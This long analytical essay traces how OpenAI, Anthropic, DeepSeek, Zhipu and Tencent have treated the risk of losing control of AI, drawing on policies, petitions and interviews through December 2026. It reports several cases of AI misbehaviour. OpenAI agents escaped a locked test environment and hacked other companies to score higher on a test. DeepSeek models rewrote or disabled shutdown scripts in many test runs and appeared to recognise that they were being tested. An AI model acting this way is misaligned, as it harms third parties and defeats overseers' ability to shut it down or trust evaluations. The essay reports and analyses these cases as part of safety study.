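In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Within a year both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and he then joined Anthropic. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power.

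The pattern repeated on a smaller scale in October 2024, when Brundage left OpenAI and the company disbanded the team he led on preparing for AGI. He had earlier reviewed Bostrom's book for an academic journal in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). OpenAI moved some of the staff to other teams, so neither case proves that safety work stopped. But a lab that keeps breaking up the groups working on its most distant and serious risks is not treating those risks as its first priority.

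OpenAI's nonprofit board also turned out to be weaker than it looked. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors did not cite a dispute about safety. But if they could not remove a chief executive they did not trust, they probably could not have made the company hold back a lucrative model either.

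Anthropic's early record was better. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, saying at the time that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. If it had released Claude then, it might have won the position that ChatGPT won a few months later. Anthropic also set up a trust whose members own no shares in the company, and gave it the power to choose a majority of the board over time.

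Both labs adopted frontier safety policies, which are rules about what protections a model needs once it reaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic adopted the stricter policy in September 2023, promising to pause training if its protections were not ready. OpenAI adopted its policy that December, and in April 2025 added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar protections. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Kaplan told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

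Kaplan's reasoning is sensible if a pause by one careful lab would only let careless ones take the lead. But the policy was meant to withstand competitive pressure, which was foreseeable in 2023. If it lasts only until rivals catch up, it does not restrain the company when restraint matters most.

Anthropic did make a large sacrifice at about the same time. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon named it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money and official goodwill for a principle, but weaker evidence of how it would act on a fear of losing control of AI, because the dispute was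 about what people might do with the technology.

In a small loss of control in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman had suggested keeping such systems off the internet in 2015. He said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

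### "Pacing the Frontier"

OpenAI disclosed the escape on 21 July. A week later, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about automating AI research. They warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, though they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

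akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list of signatories on the first day. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Altman and Hassabis were not on that list, although OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatures, among them that of Sutskever, who by then had his own lab, Willison (2026) reported.

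Nobody on the first day's list, including the 267 people who signed anonymously, named a Chinese lab as their employer. That is only weak evidence that staff at Chinese labs are unconcerned, because they would have been petitioning a foreign government that restricts their access to chips, alongside competitors who often cite China as a reason to move fast.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The figures are rough because the staff counts came from LinkedIn and some of the Google signatories may have worked outside DeepMind. Anthropic's rate may be higher because working there makes people more worried, or because worried people choose to work there. Signing was also easier at a company whose chief executive had signed.

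The signatories held different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Nicholas Joseph leads the first and largest stage of training for Claude, which contributes to the acceleration of AI. He wrote that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down deliberately, because rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society.

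Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the statement "softpedaling". He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it as much as experts disagree about AI. The blogger thezvi replied that the statement needed vague wording to get so many signatures. An earlier, more demanding statement supports thezvi's point. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Future of Life Institute (2025) counted only six signatories at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, and no leaders from any of the three. The chief executive of Zhipu, a Chinese lab, signed it.

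### Amodei's proposals in autumn 2026

On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the leading labs had to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States work with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. Musk, who now ran the rival lab xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, and Hassabis also backed the call.

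Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others and has begun working with some. In November Amodei went further and outlined a law for the most advanced AI. The law would require companies to assess risks, allow outside testing and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also set a "speed limit" to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. This might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government could block training that looked too dangerous.

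The speed limit is the proposal most directly aimed at loss of control. If each generation of AI builds the next within weeks, people may have no time to notice that something has gone wrong. A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days gives them time to look, but it helps only if that is long enough to find a hidden flaw and every leading lab must comply.

Amodei had support from rival executives but little from politicians. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Amodei was not asking for a moratorium, but the objection about China applies to any slowdown that China does not join. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for his legislative ideas.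 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Chinese critics made similar charges.

### Is the concern self-serving?

People have accused these labs of using fear as advertising since at least 2019. That February, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because of possible misuse, and many researchers called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Customers who hear that a product is dangerously powerful also hear that it is powerful. Quartz made a related point about Amodei's long January 2026 essay on AI risk, saying it also read as "a positioning statement".

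The objection in Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is better because it does not depend on anyone being insincere. A slower race tends to suit whoever is ahead, and when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning and advertising a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf argues that even if Amodei means every word, the industry should not set its own limits.

Musk's record supports the cynics more than Anthropic's does. In March 2023 he registered the company that became xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

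Anthropic's main reply is that it has made sacrifices for its principles, and Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead. The delayed release of Claude and the break with the Pentagon support this claim. When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, Amodei answered that it had supported a California safety law that exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, so it could hardly have been trying to crush start-ups. His answer is fair about start-ups but less convincing about large rivals, and Anthropic's support for export controls plainly hurts its Chinese rivals.

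Altman defended moving fast for a different reason. In February 2023 he argued that reaching AGI sooner and more gradually would be safer, because if labs waited, chips would accumulate and a later breakthrough could make AI suddenly much more capable. This argument makes sense only if the supply of chips grows regardless of what the labs do. OpenAI later announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres with its partners, which would greatly increase the computing power available for such a sudden advance.

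The timing of Altman's and Amodei's concern about AI suggests that it was not all marketing. Altman published his warnings before he had an AI company, and Amodei was writing about AI safety in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Commercial interest may still have shaped how they acted on that concern, particularly which kinds of slowdown they were willing to support.

### If the worried founders sped up AGI

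The people who worried most about AGI did some of the most important work towards it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, Leike and Legg, published a way to train AI from human judgements, because they wanted machines to pursue what people actually want. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour, a second system learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the first learns to score well on those predictions. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people found useful.

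In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei, showed that language models improve predictably with size. Given plenty of data and computing power, a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is its number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger therefore cuts the error by about 16%. The improvement is modest but reliable, so every lab with enough money now had a way to make progress.

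Google might have done all this anyway. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and it had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out. So the founders may have brought AGI forward by only a year or two, perhaps less. But OpenAI began as a response to DeepMind, and Anthropic as a response to OpenAI, so both times people who did not trust an existing lab with AGI added another competitor.

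Whether this was a mistake depends on how much safer the new lab is and how much it speeds up everyone else. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab builds AGI first and 10% if a careful one does. A new careful lab with a 30% chance of being first lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17%. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety, and this adds more than three percentage points to the risk, the new lab makes the world less safe. If the lab's example also leads careless labs to cut their own risk from 20% to 18%, the competition can add up to 4.4 points before the lab does more harm than good. Amodei's case depends heavily on this influence over other labs. His stories about recruits suggest that it exists, but nobody has measured it, and the weakening of both labs' safety policies suggests that competition also pushes companies to be less careful.

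A founder's decision to build AGI is therefore weak evidence of whether the founder fears it. Someone who thinks AGI is dangerous but inevitable can find a reason to build it, and will then need the same kinds of engineers and chips as someone who isn't worried. Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, told Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but that Anthropic was also a case of "proliferation".

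## DeepSeek, founded from a hedge fund

DeepSeek is an AI lab in Hangzhou, China. It became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model matched some of the best American systems on reasoning problems and cost much less to use. Liang Wenfeng founded the lab in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models to find patterns in market prices and trade on them. Liang has put more of his own wealth into AGI than most founders have, and has said less about its dangers.

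### From trading to AGI

Liang grew up in a small city in Guangdong, where his father taught primary school. He studied AI at Zhejiang University. In July 2024 he told the Chinese journalist Lily Yu that he and his colleagues had spent 16 years building their business, although outsiders had noticed only what High-Flyer did after 2015.

High-Flyer, a hedge fund, needed powerful computers to train its trading models. Its first large cluster had about 1,100 graphics chips. The second, which it began building in 2021, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the chip that many labs then used to train language models. The United States restricted exports of such chips to China in October 2022, and ChatGPT came out the following month. By then High-Flyer owned hardware that few Chinese companies outside the technology giants could match. In spring 2023 it announced a research group to work on AGI, and that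 July it turned the group into a separate company, DeepSeek.

At first High-Flyer paid for everything. Liang told Yu that he had no plans to raise money, and that the problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Unlike DeepMind's founders, he never had to go looking for a patron, but this also meant that no worried investor had a chance to ask for safety conditions. Outside money came later. Tencent and the battery maker CATL backed the company's latest funding round, worth $15 billion, according to Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*

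Liang hired mostly new graduates of top Chinese universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies, and people a few years into their careers. He said he looked for passion and curiosity. Nobody on the team behind the V2 model of 2024 had come back from abroad. DeepSeek's recruits had surely come across the idea of AI catastrophe, since they read the same research papers as everyone else in the field. But unlike Legg's recruits at DeepMind, they could learn to expect AGI without anyone they knew telling them to fear it.

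A career in quantitative finance does not itself prevent such worries. Sam Bankman-Fried, an early Anthropic investor, had worked for a quantitative trading firm. But he had also been part of effective altruism since university, and Liang had no connection to the movement.

### Liang's reasons in 2023 and 2024

In a May 2023 interview, Liang said curiosity was his main reason for pursuing AGI. He suspected that human thought might be largely language, in which case AGI might emerge from language models. He also wanted small developers to have cheap access to large models, so that a few companies would not monopolise the technology.

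A year later he talked more about China, telling Yu that Chinese companies had spent 30 years making money from other people's inventions and that the country should become a contributor "instead of freeriding". He thought Chinese AI's real gap with America's was one of originality versus imitation, not the year or two that people often cited. Asked how long AGI would take, he said it could be "two, five, or ten years" but would come in our lifetimes. That range is similar to the forecasts of DeepMind founders Legg and Hassabis.

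Liang also promised to keep publishing DeepSeek's models. He thought that secrecy gave a company only a temporary advantage, and that openness won respect and attracted talented people. Neither he nor Yu discussed whether a published model could do harm, or whether AGI could be dangerous in any other way. According to the introduction to the English translation, DeepSeek's mission statement did not mention safety or the stakes for humanity, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity".

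This is weak evidence that Liang was unworried, because what founders say in private is more revealing. Musk and Altman also left danger out of their draft announcement of OpenAI, although they were writing to each other about the danger at the time.

### The investor meeting of May 2026

In July 2026 a transcript of a private meeting between Liang and a group of investors spread on Chinese social media. 虎嗅's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), the version on the Chinese news site Huxiu, warns at the start that its text came from a PDF dated 20 May, which someone had made by running a recording through speech recognition and cleaning up the result with AI. It adds that nobody at Huxiu had heard the recording and that some names and figures may be wrong.

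DeepSeek has not confirmed the record, as Feng (2026) noted soon after the leak in *Low profile, high AI ambition*, but it is probably genuine. An institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for it to the National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026). Liang spoke for about two and a half hours and then took questions for about another hour. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that the leak reportedly made him so angry that he paused a new funding round, which he would be unlikely to do if the record were forged.

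Liang seems to have spoken freely. The moderator asked the investors not to pass on sensitive details, and ChinaTalk highlights his remark that DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant chips". If he was willing to say that to investors, he was probably not avoiding the subject of AI risk out of fear of the authorities. But he wanted the investors' money, which gave him a good reason not to dwell on catastrophe.

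### From agents to self-improvement

Liang described the path to AGI as a staircase, with each step building on the last. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The step for 2026 was agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training has finished, would come next.

Liang explained continual learning with the example of a new employee, who needs about two months to get to know a company. After that, a manager can say "fetch Xiao Wang" and the employee knows whom to look for. An AI system still needs someone to explain who Xiao Wang is, where to find him and how to approach him. Liang thought a model that learned on the job could replace employees, but he admitted that nobody had yet found a method that worked well.

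Liang expected that once models could learn continually, they would do everything people can do, including research on their own successors. He called this a "singularity", although he thought it would be a long and gradual change. When an investor asked whether there would be a tipping point, he said no, but added that progress would be non-linear because AI can speed up AI research. He expected robots that do housework and look after old people to come last, and he liked this order because self-improving models could do most of the work of developing the robots.

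He said that the first purpose of DeepSeek's models was to help DeepSeek build the next ones, because this was the fastest way to AGI. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and he wanted to reach it as soon as he could. About two months later, *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by lab employees, warned about the same process.

Liang seemed relaxed even though he had high expectations for AI. He told the investors that it could go beyond human knowledge, as the Go program AlphaGo had done when it played a move no human had thought of, and that he could not see where the limit was. His view does not fit the blogger jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies expect AGI but not superintelligence. Liang's belief in gradual change may better explain why he seemed relaxed, since people would have longer to notice problems and correct them. This is a guess, because he never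 made that argument.

### What Liang means by "restraint"

Liang repeatedly told the investors that DeepSeek succeeds through restraint. He meant restraint about money, whereas in the Western debate about AI the word would suggest holding back a dangerous model or slowing down research. He thought AI might eventually account for a tenth of the economy, which is too much for any company to keep for itself. He believed a company that wanted 5% of the world's output would lose to one content with 1%.

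DeepSeek therefore sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. Liang estimated that an Nvidia chip lasts about five years, so at that rate it would earn back its cost six times. He thought the company could charge twice as much and lose few customers. He said his staff cheered when the company cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been.

He used the same word for turning down distractions. DeepSeek did not try hard to keep the many users who arrived in early 2025, and it stays out of video generation, which he considered a good business but irrelevant to intelligence. He also tried to keep assigned work below half of his researchers' time so they could spend the rest on their own ideas.

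This restraint was meant to make AGI more likely, and it did not extend to the speed of the work. Liang said he would buy every chip he could get at a reasonable price and would ideally spend all the new money within six months. He expected to publish even DeepSeek's strongest models, because he saw no advantage in keeping them closed.

Liang was also willing to help competitors, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, reproduce DeepSeek's work. He thought the market was large enough for everyone and he lost nothing by helping. His offer had nothing to do with avoiding a race, unlike the promise in OpenAI's Charter.

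### What Liang said about danger

The record, about 34,000 Chinese characters long, does not contain the words for safety (安全), loss of control (失控) or alignment (对齐). The word for risk (风险) appears four times, always in connection with business. Liang first mentioned risk as one reason he expected equipment to pay for itself quickly. Later he said that as long as the team stayed together, there was basically no risk of failing to reach AGI, only of reaching it late. He called losing staff the company's biggest risk, then said the recent funding round had greatly reduced it because employees now held valuable stock options.

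Software produced the transcript and might have missed a word, but it is very unlikely to have missed a whole discussion of danger. ChinaTalk also found that the dangers of AGI "never come up".

Liang worried that DeepSeek would not be able to buy enough chips. When he discussed other companies running DeepSeek's models on their own computers, he said his only concern was that they might set them up badly or at too high a cost. If he had feared that strangers would misuse an open model or lose control of it, he would have had an obvious reason to say so then.

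The investors showed no more interest in the subject, asking instead about chips, staff, profits and the route to AGI. Their closest question was about hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that models produce. Liang treated these as a product problem that more training could reduce, and said it was not a priority.

He does care about how his work affects other people, and he seems to expect the effects to be good. He told the investors that he and his colleagues had started out with great goodwill towards the world and wanted to make something useful to humanity.

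Suppose there was a 50% chance before the meeting that Liang was worried, and that a worried founder would not mention it in such a meeting half the time. His silence then lowers the chance that he was worried to 33%. He could well have been worried privately, but his plans also suggest he wasn't, since he wanted to build models that improve themselves and make them available to everyone as soon as he could buy the chips.

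Liang accepts one step of the argument for AI catastrophe, that AGI is coming, and does not discuss the others. He may have considered and rejected them, or he may never have given them much attention. The difference matters for predicting what he will do, because a person who has never thought about an argument may still be persuaded by it. Either way, he seems to have spent years expecting AGI without becoming afraid of it.

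### What his colleagues worry about

DeepSeek's staff have expressed more concern than Liang has. In November 2025 he sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, to speak in his place at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) summarises the speech. Chen said that AGI had been DeepSeek's fundamental goal from the beginning, and that he expected people and AI to enjoy a "honeymoon period" of three to five years. He said that within five to ten years AI would start to replace some workers, and that technology companies should act as "whistle-blowers" who tell the public which jobs and skills are at risk. Within 10 to 20 years, he said, AI might replace so many people that it destabilised society, and the companies would have to become "guardians" of human safety.

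Chen's reasoning started close to the usual argument for catastrophe. He said that earlier machines had been objects of human intelligence, whereas AI could become an independent intelligence that surpasses ours. He then asked whether such a machine would leave us any work, where many people in the West would have asked whether it would obey us. His phrase about guarding human safety could cover loss of control, but everything around it concerned jobs and social order. Mass unemployment is a different fear from losing control of AI, but it would be a serious problem, and he deserves credit for raising it when his company had little to gain. The speech did not commit DeepSeek to any action.

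A DeepSeek developer posted a bleak message on WeChat on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for the leading labs to slow down. 박 (2026) reported on the post for a South Korean news site in *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격*. The developer wrote that humanity had never hesitated to destroy itself. He said he had no choice but to join a cruel arms race, because other companies would carry on and overpower him even if he resigned or sabotaged the training of a model.

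He foresaw either a communist society of great abundance or a ruined world like the one in the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. He thought the second was more likely if a few technology companies controlled the best AI and everyone else had to make do with weak systems. He trusted neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to share AGI. He compared Anthropic getting it first to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted this was somewhat exaggerated. The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days. On the second day he added that these were only his personal opinions and that he had not meant to attack Anthropic.

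The danger he explained was that a small group would own AI. OpenAI's founders had feared the same of DeepMind, while he feared it of the safety-minded American labs. His talk of self-destruction sounds like concern about catastrophe, but he never explained how AI would destroy us. Openness is a natural remedy for monopoly, but open-weight models may increase the danger of losing control of AI.

The evidence closest to Liang himself is one word in a recent DeepSeek paper that he co-authored. Thorbecke reported in October that the paper warned that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". The word could describe an agent that deletes the wrong file by mistake, or one that deceives its users to achieve a goal. An engineer has to guard against both in much the same way, for instance by limiting which files the agent can reach. Liang put his name to a warning about agents, which is more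 than he told the investors in May, but the paper does not show that he expects agents to escape human control, let alone that he expects a catastrophe.

### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

In November 2026 DeepSeek took a step that was harder to dismiss as talk when it paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test its flagship model, V4 Pro, and publish the results.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the consultancy alone designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. The testers had the same kind of outside access to the model as a customer. They covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

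They found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It was also considerably safer than the version DeepSeek had released in April, and showed only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act in secret for long periods. The main concerns were cyberattacks and biology. For example, the model could help a user find and exploit weaknesses in software, though it could not carry out a complete attack alone.

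The results on shutdown were less comforting. V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. Guardrails are extra safeguards that a company puts around a model when it runs the service itself. The higher figure matters more for an open-weight model, because people who download it don't get guardrails unless they add their own. Determined attempts to get around the model's safety training also lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle too.

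An earlier test of a smaller model suggests why this happens. Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, tested V4.1 Flash in October without funding or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow shutdown. This looks more like excessive persistence in finishing a task than self-preservation, although a very capable system with the same persistence could still be dangerous. Both Fangcun and Concordia AI noticed that the models often seemed to recognize that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

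DeepSeek could have ordered the Concordia AI tests without anyone there fearing loss of control, since customers and regulators like independent checks and a good result is useful publicity. Still, a company that saw loss of control as an American fantasy would have had little reason to pay for a test of it, and DeepSeek also gave up the right to suppress an embarrassing result. The evaluation therefore required a sacrifice of money and reputation, though a fairly small one. It did not delay the release, because the tests covered the August version of V4 Pro and Concordia AI published the results in late November, when DeepSeek could no longer recall the copies that people had downloaded.

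### A policy on when to withhold a model

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing AI risks, in which it stated for the first time when it would withhold a model's weights. It named four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, loss of control meant that people might no longer be able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The policy also distinguishes a model's ability to deceive people from its tendency to do so, and takes into account the resources a model can use and the setting in which it runs. Bengio and colleagues set out much the same conditions for loss of control.

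DeepSeek sorts each model into one of three levels in each area of risk:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after the usual safety checks.
- **L2:** The model equals or beats the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones. DeepSeek must study how close it comes to certain "red lines", and an ethics committee must approve the release.
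- **L3:** The model equals or beats the best models of any kind. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety.

The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Before publishing any model, DeepSeek also tests it without the guardrails of its own service, which is sensible given what Concordia AI found.

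This is a clear change from May, when Liang saw no advantage in closed models and expected to publish even his best ones. His goal had not changed in those seven months, so a new belief in AGI does not explain the shift, but regulation may be part of the reason. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose AI lists almost the same four risks, and DeepSeek borrowed the term "systemic risk", which EU law also uses. A company can adopt such a list because it is worried about the risks, wants to keep selling in Europe, or both.

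Using the policy would hurt DeepSeek, because the company relies on openness to recruit staff and win respect. So far the policy probably would not have stopped anything. Concordia AI placed V4 Pro below the best open-weight models in every area, so the model would most likely count as L1. The levels are also relative, so if another company publishes a more dangerous model, the bar for L1 rises and DeepSeek can release a similarly dangerous one with only routine checks. OpenAI's policy has a similar weakness. DeepSeek has yet to make a sacrifice as visible as Anthropic's decision, reported by 刘, to postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

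By 4 December DeepSeek had taken the document off its website, although users had saved copies, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The removal does not mean that DeepSeek has abandoned the policy, but outsiders will find it hard to hold the company to rules that it no longer publishes and can quietly change.

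## Zhipu, from a university laboratory, and Tencent, from an internet platform

Some Chinese labs have been more vocal about danger than Liang. Zhipu, a Beijing company that makes the GLM family of models and calls itself Z.ai abroad, signed an international safety agreement in 2024, and its chief executive backed a ban on superintelligence the following year. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, hired its chief AI scientist from OpenAI. Zhipu's history can help show whether a lab founded without concern about catastrophe becomes concerned as its models improve. Tencent's history can help show whether people who move between labs bring that concern with them.

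### Zhipu's origins at Tsinghua

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He finished his studies there in 2006 and became known for AMiner, a search engine for academic research. His group later specialised in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, and in graph neural networks, which learn from such links.

In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, a shortened translation of a January 2026 conference in Beijing, Tang recalls that in 2019 his group began to ask whether machines could think "even just a little bit, like humans". With Tsinghua's support, they turned their research into a company that year. The lab was doing well internationally in graph research, but it paused that work and everyone moved to large models. This was a bold decision in the year of GPT-2, three years before ChatGPT. By 2021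 Tang was leading work on Wu Dao 2.0, a 1.75-trillion-parameter model, at a state-backed institute in Beijing.

AGI seems to have become Zhipu's goal gradually. Tang said he had "happened to encounter AGI" and that it suited him because it rewards years of steady effort. Legg, by contrast, had been forecasting human-level AI for about a decade before he co-founded DeepMind. By July 2026, Zhipu was clearly pursuing AGI, and *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) described the company as putting that goal ahead of quick profits.

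Zhipu's founders came from a university department, and its later investors included Alibaba, Tencent and several state funds. ChinaTalk describes Zhipu as focused on state customers. Nobody from the risk community played a part, and Tang's account of the founding does not mention danger. Tang thought computers' advantages in storage, programming and search might add up to "superintelligence", by which he meant something that exceeds people in certain areas. He also thought machine self-awareness was possible and worth exploring.

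### What Zhipu signed in Seoul

Zhipu made its first major statement on severe risks in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. It was the only company from mainland China among the 16 signatories, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral.

Each company promised to publish, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, a framework for managing severe risks. The framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable without adequate protection, and explain how the company would stay below them. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies also promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models, and to protect unreleased parameters from theft.

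Zhipu missed the deadline for publishing the safety framework it had committed to in Seoul. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, and Zhipu was not among them. Neither were IBM and Mistral, so the failure was not specific to Chinese companies. Writing a framework is harder than signing a commitment, because a company has to decide in advance what would make it stop and then let outsiders hold it to that decision. A signature is evidently a poor guide to what a lab will do, since even DeepSeek, which never signed in Seoul, published such a policy in December 2026, although it soon took the document down.

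### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed domestic AI safety commitments organised by a government-backed industry alliance. The signatories included Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a subsidiary of ByteDance.

They promised to set up teams and procedures for managing risk, and to "red-team" their models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They also promised to protect their data and computer systems, tell the public more about what their models can and cannot do, and study the risks of the most advanced AI. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not have to name a level of danger at which they would stop.

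Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers were converging on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville disagreed in an article for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics. He pointed to an AI safety standard that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, with input from 10 of the 17 companies. It covers 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. Companies must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

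Colville also tried some of the resulting chatbots. When he asked in English for programmes that preserve Uyghur culture, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and a DeepSeek model named none and praised the government's work. GLM-4.5 also denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

These answers are good evidence of censorship, but not that the companies ignore other dangers. A lab can censor its chatbot and also test whether the chatbot helps people build weapons. The more serious problem is that a company cannot legally launch a chatbot for the Chinese public until it has met the regulator's standard, but nobody can punish it for neglecting a voluntary promise to study catastrophic risks. If its safety team is short of time, the political tests will come first. The pledge also had official backing, which gave companies an obvious reason to join, so their signatures are only weak evidence of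 what their founders fear.

### The chief executive and the superintelligence ban

In October 2025, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, took the more surprising step of signing the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Chang in *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*. Other signatories included Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

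The statement's preamble lists loss of control and human extinction among the concerns about superintelligence. In this case, the head of a Chinese lab without roots in the risk community went further than the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Zhang's motives may have been mixed. Karpf's objection to Amodei was that a slower race suits whoever is ahead. This does not apply to Zhang, whose company is behind, but a ban at the frontier would give that company time to catch up. Tang said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models might still be widening. Zhang could also have seen superintelligence as a distant problem for somebody else, in which case he would have given up little by signing. Still, he had no need to sign a foreign petition against a technology that his own company might one day want to sell, so the simplest explanation is that he found the worry reasonable.

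### The "Touch High" plan

In July 2026 Tang sent his staff a short letter announcing a plan called "Touch High" (摸高). Its four priorities were long tasks, autonomous agent systems, full self-training and "extreme safety governance", according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026).

字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), a commentary that mixes Tang's ideas with the writer's own, explains what the first three would involve. Searching for a flaw in software is an example of a long task. The model has to read the code, set up a test system, try different attacks and rule out false alarms. It doesn't need to be more skilled than the best human hackers, because thousands of copies can work around the clock. In an agent system, many models divide up the work and check one another. Tang, who used to talk about one-person companies, now foresees companies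 with no employees.

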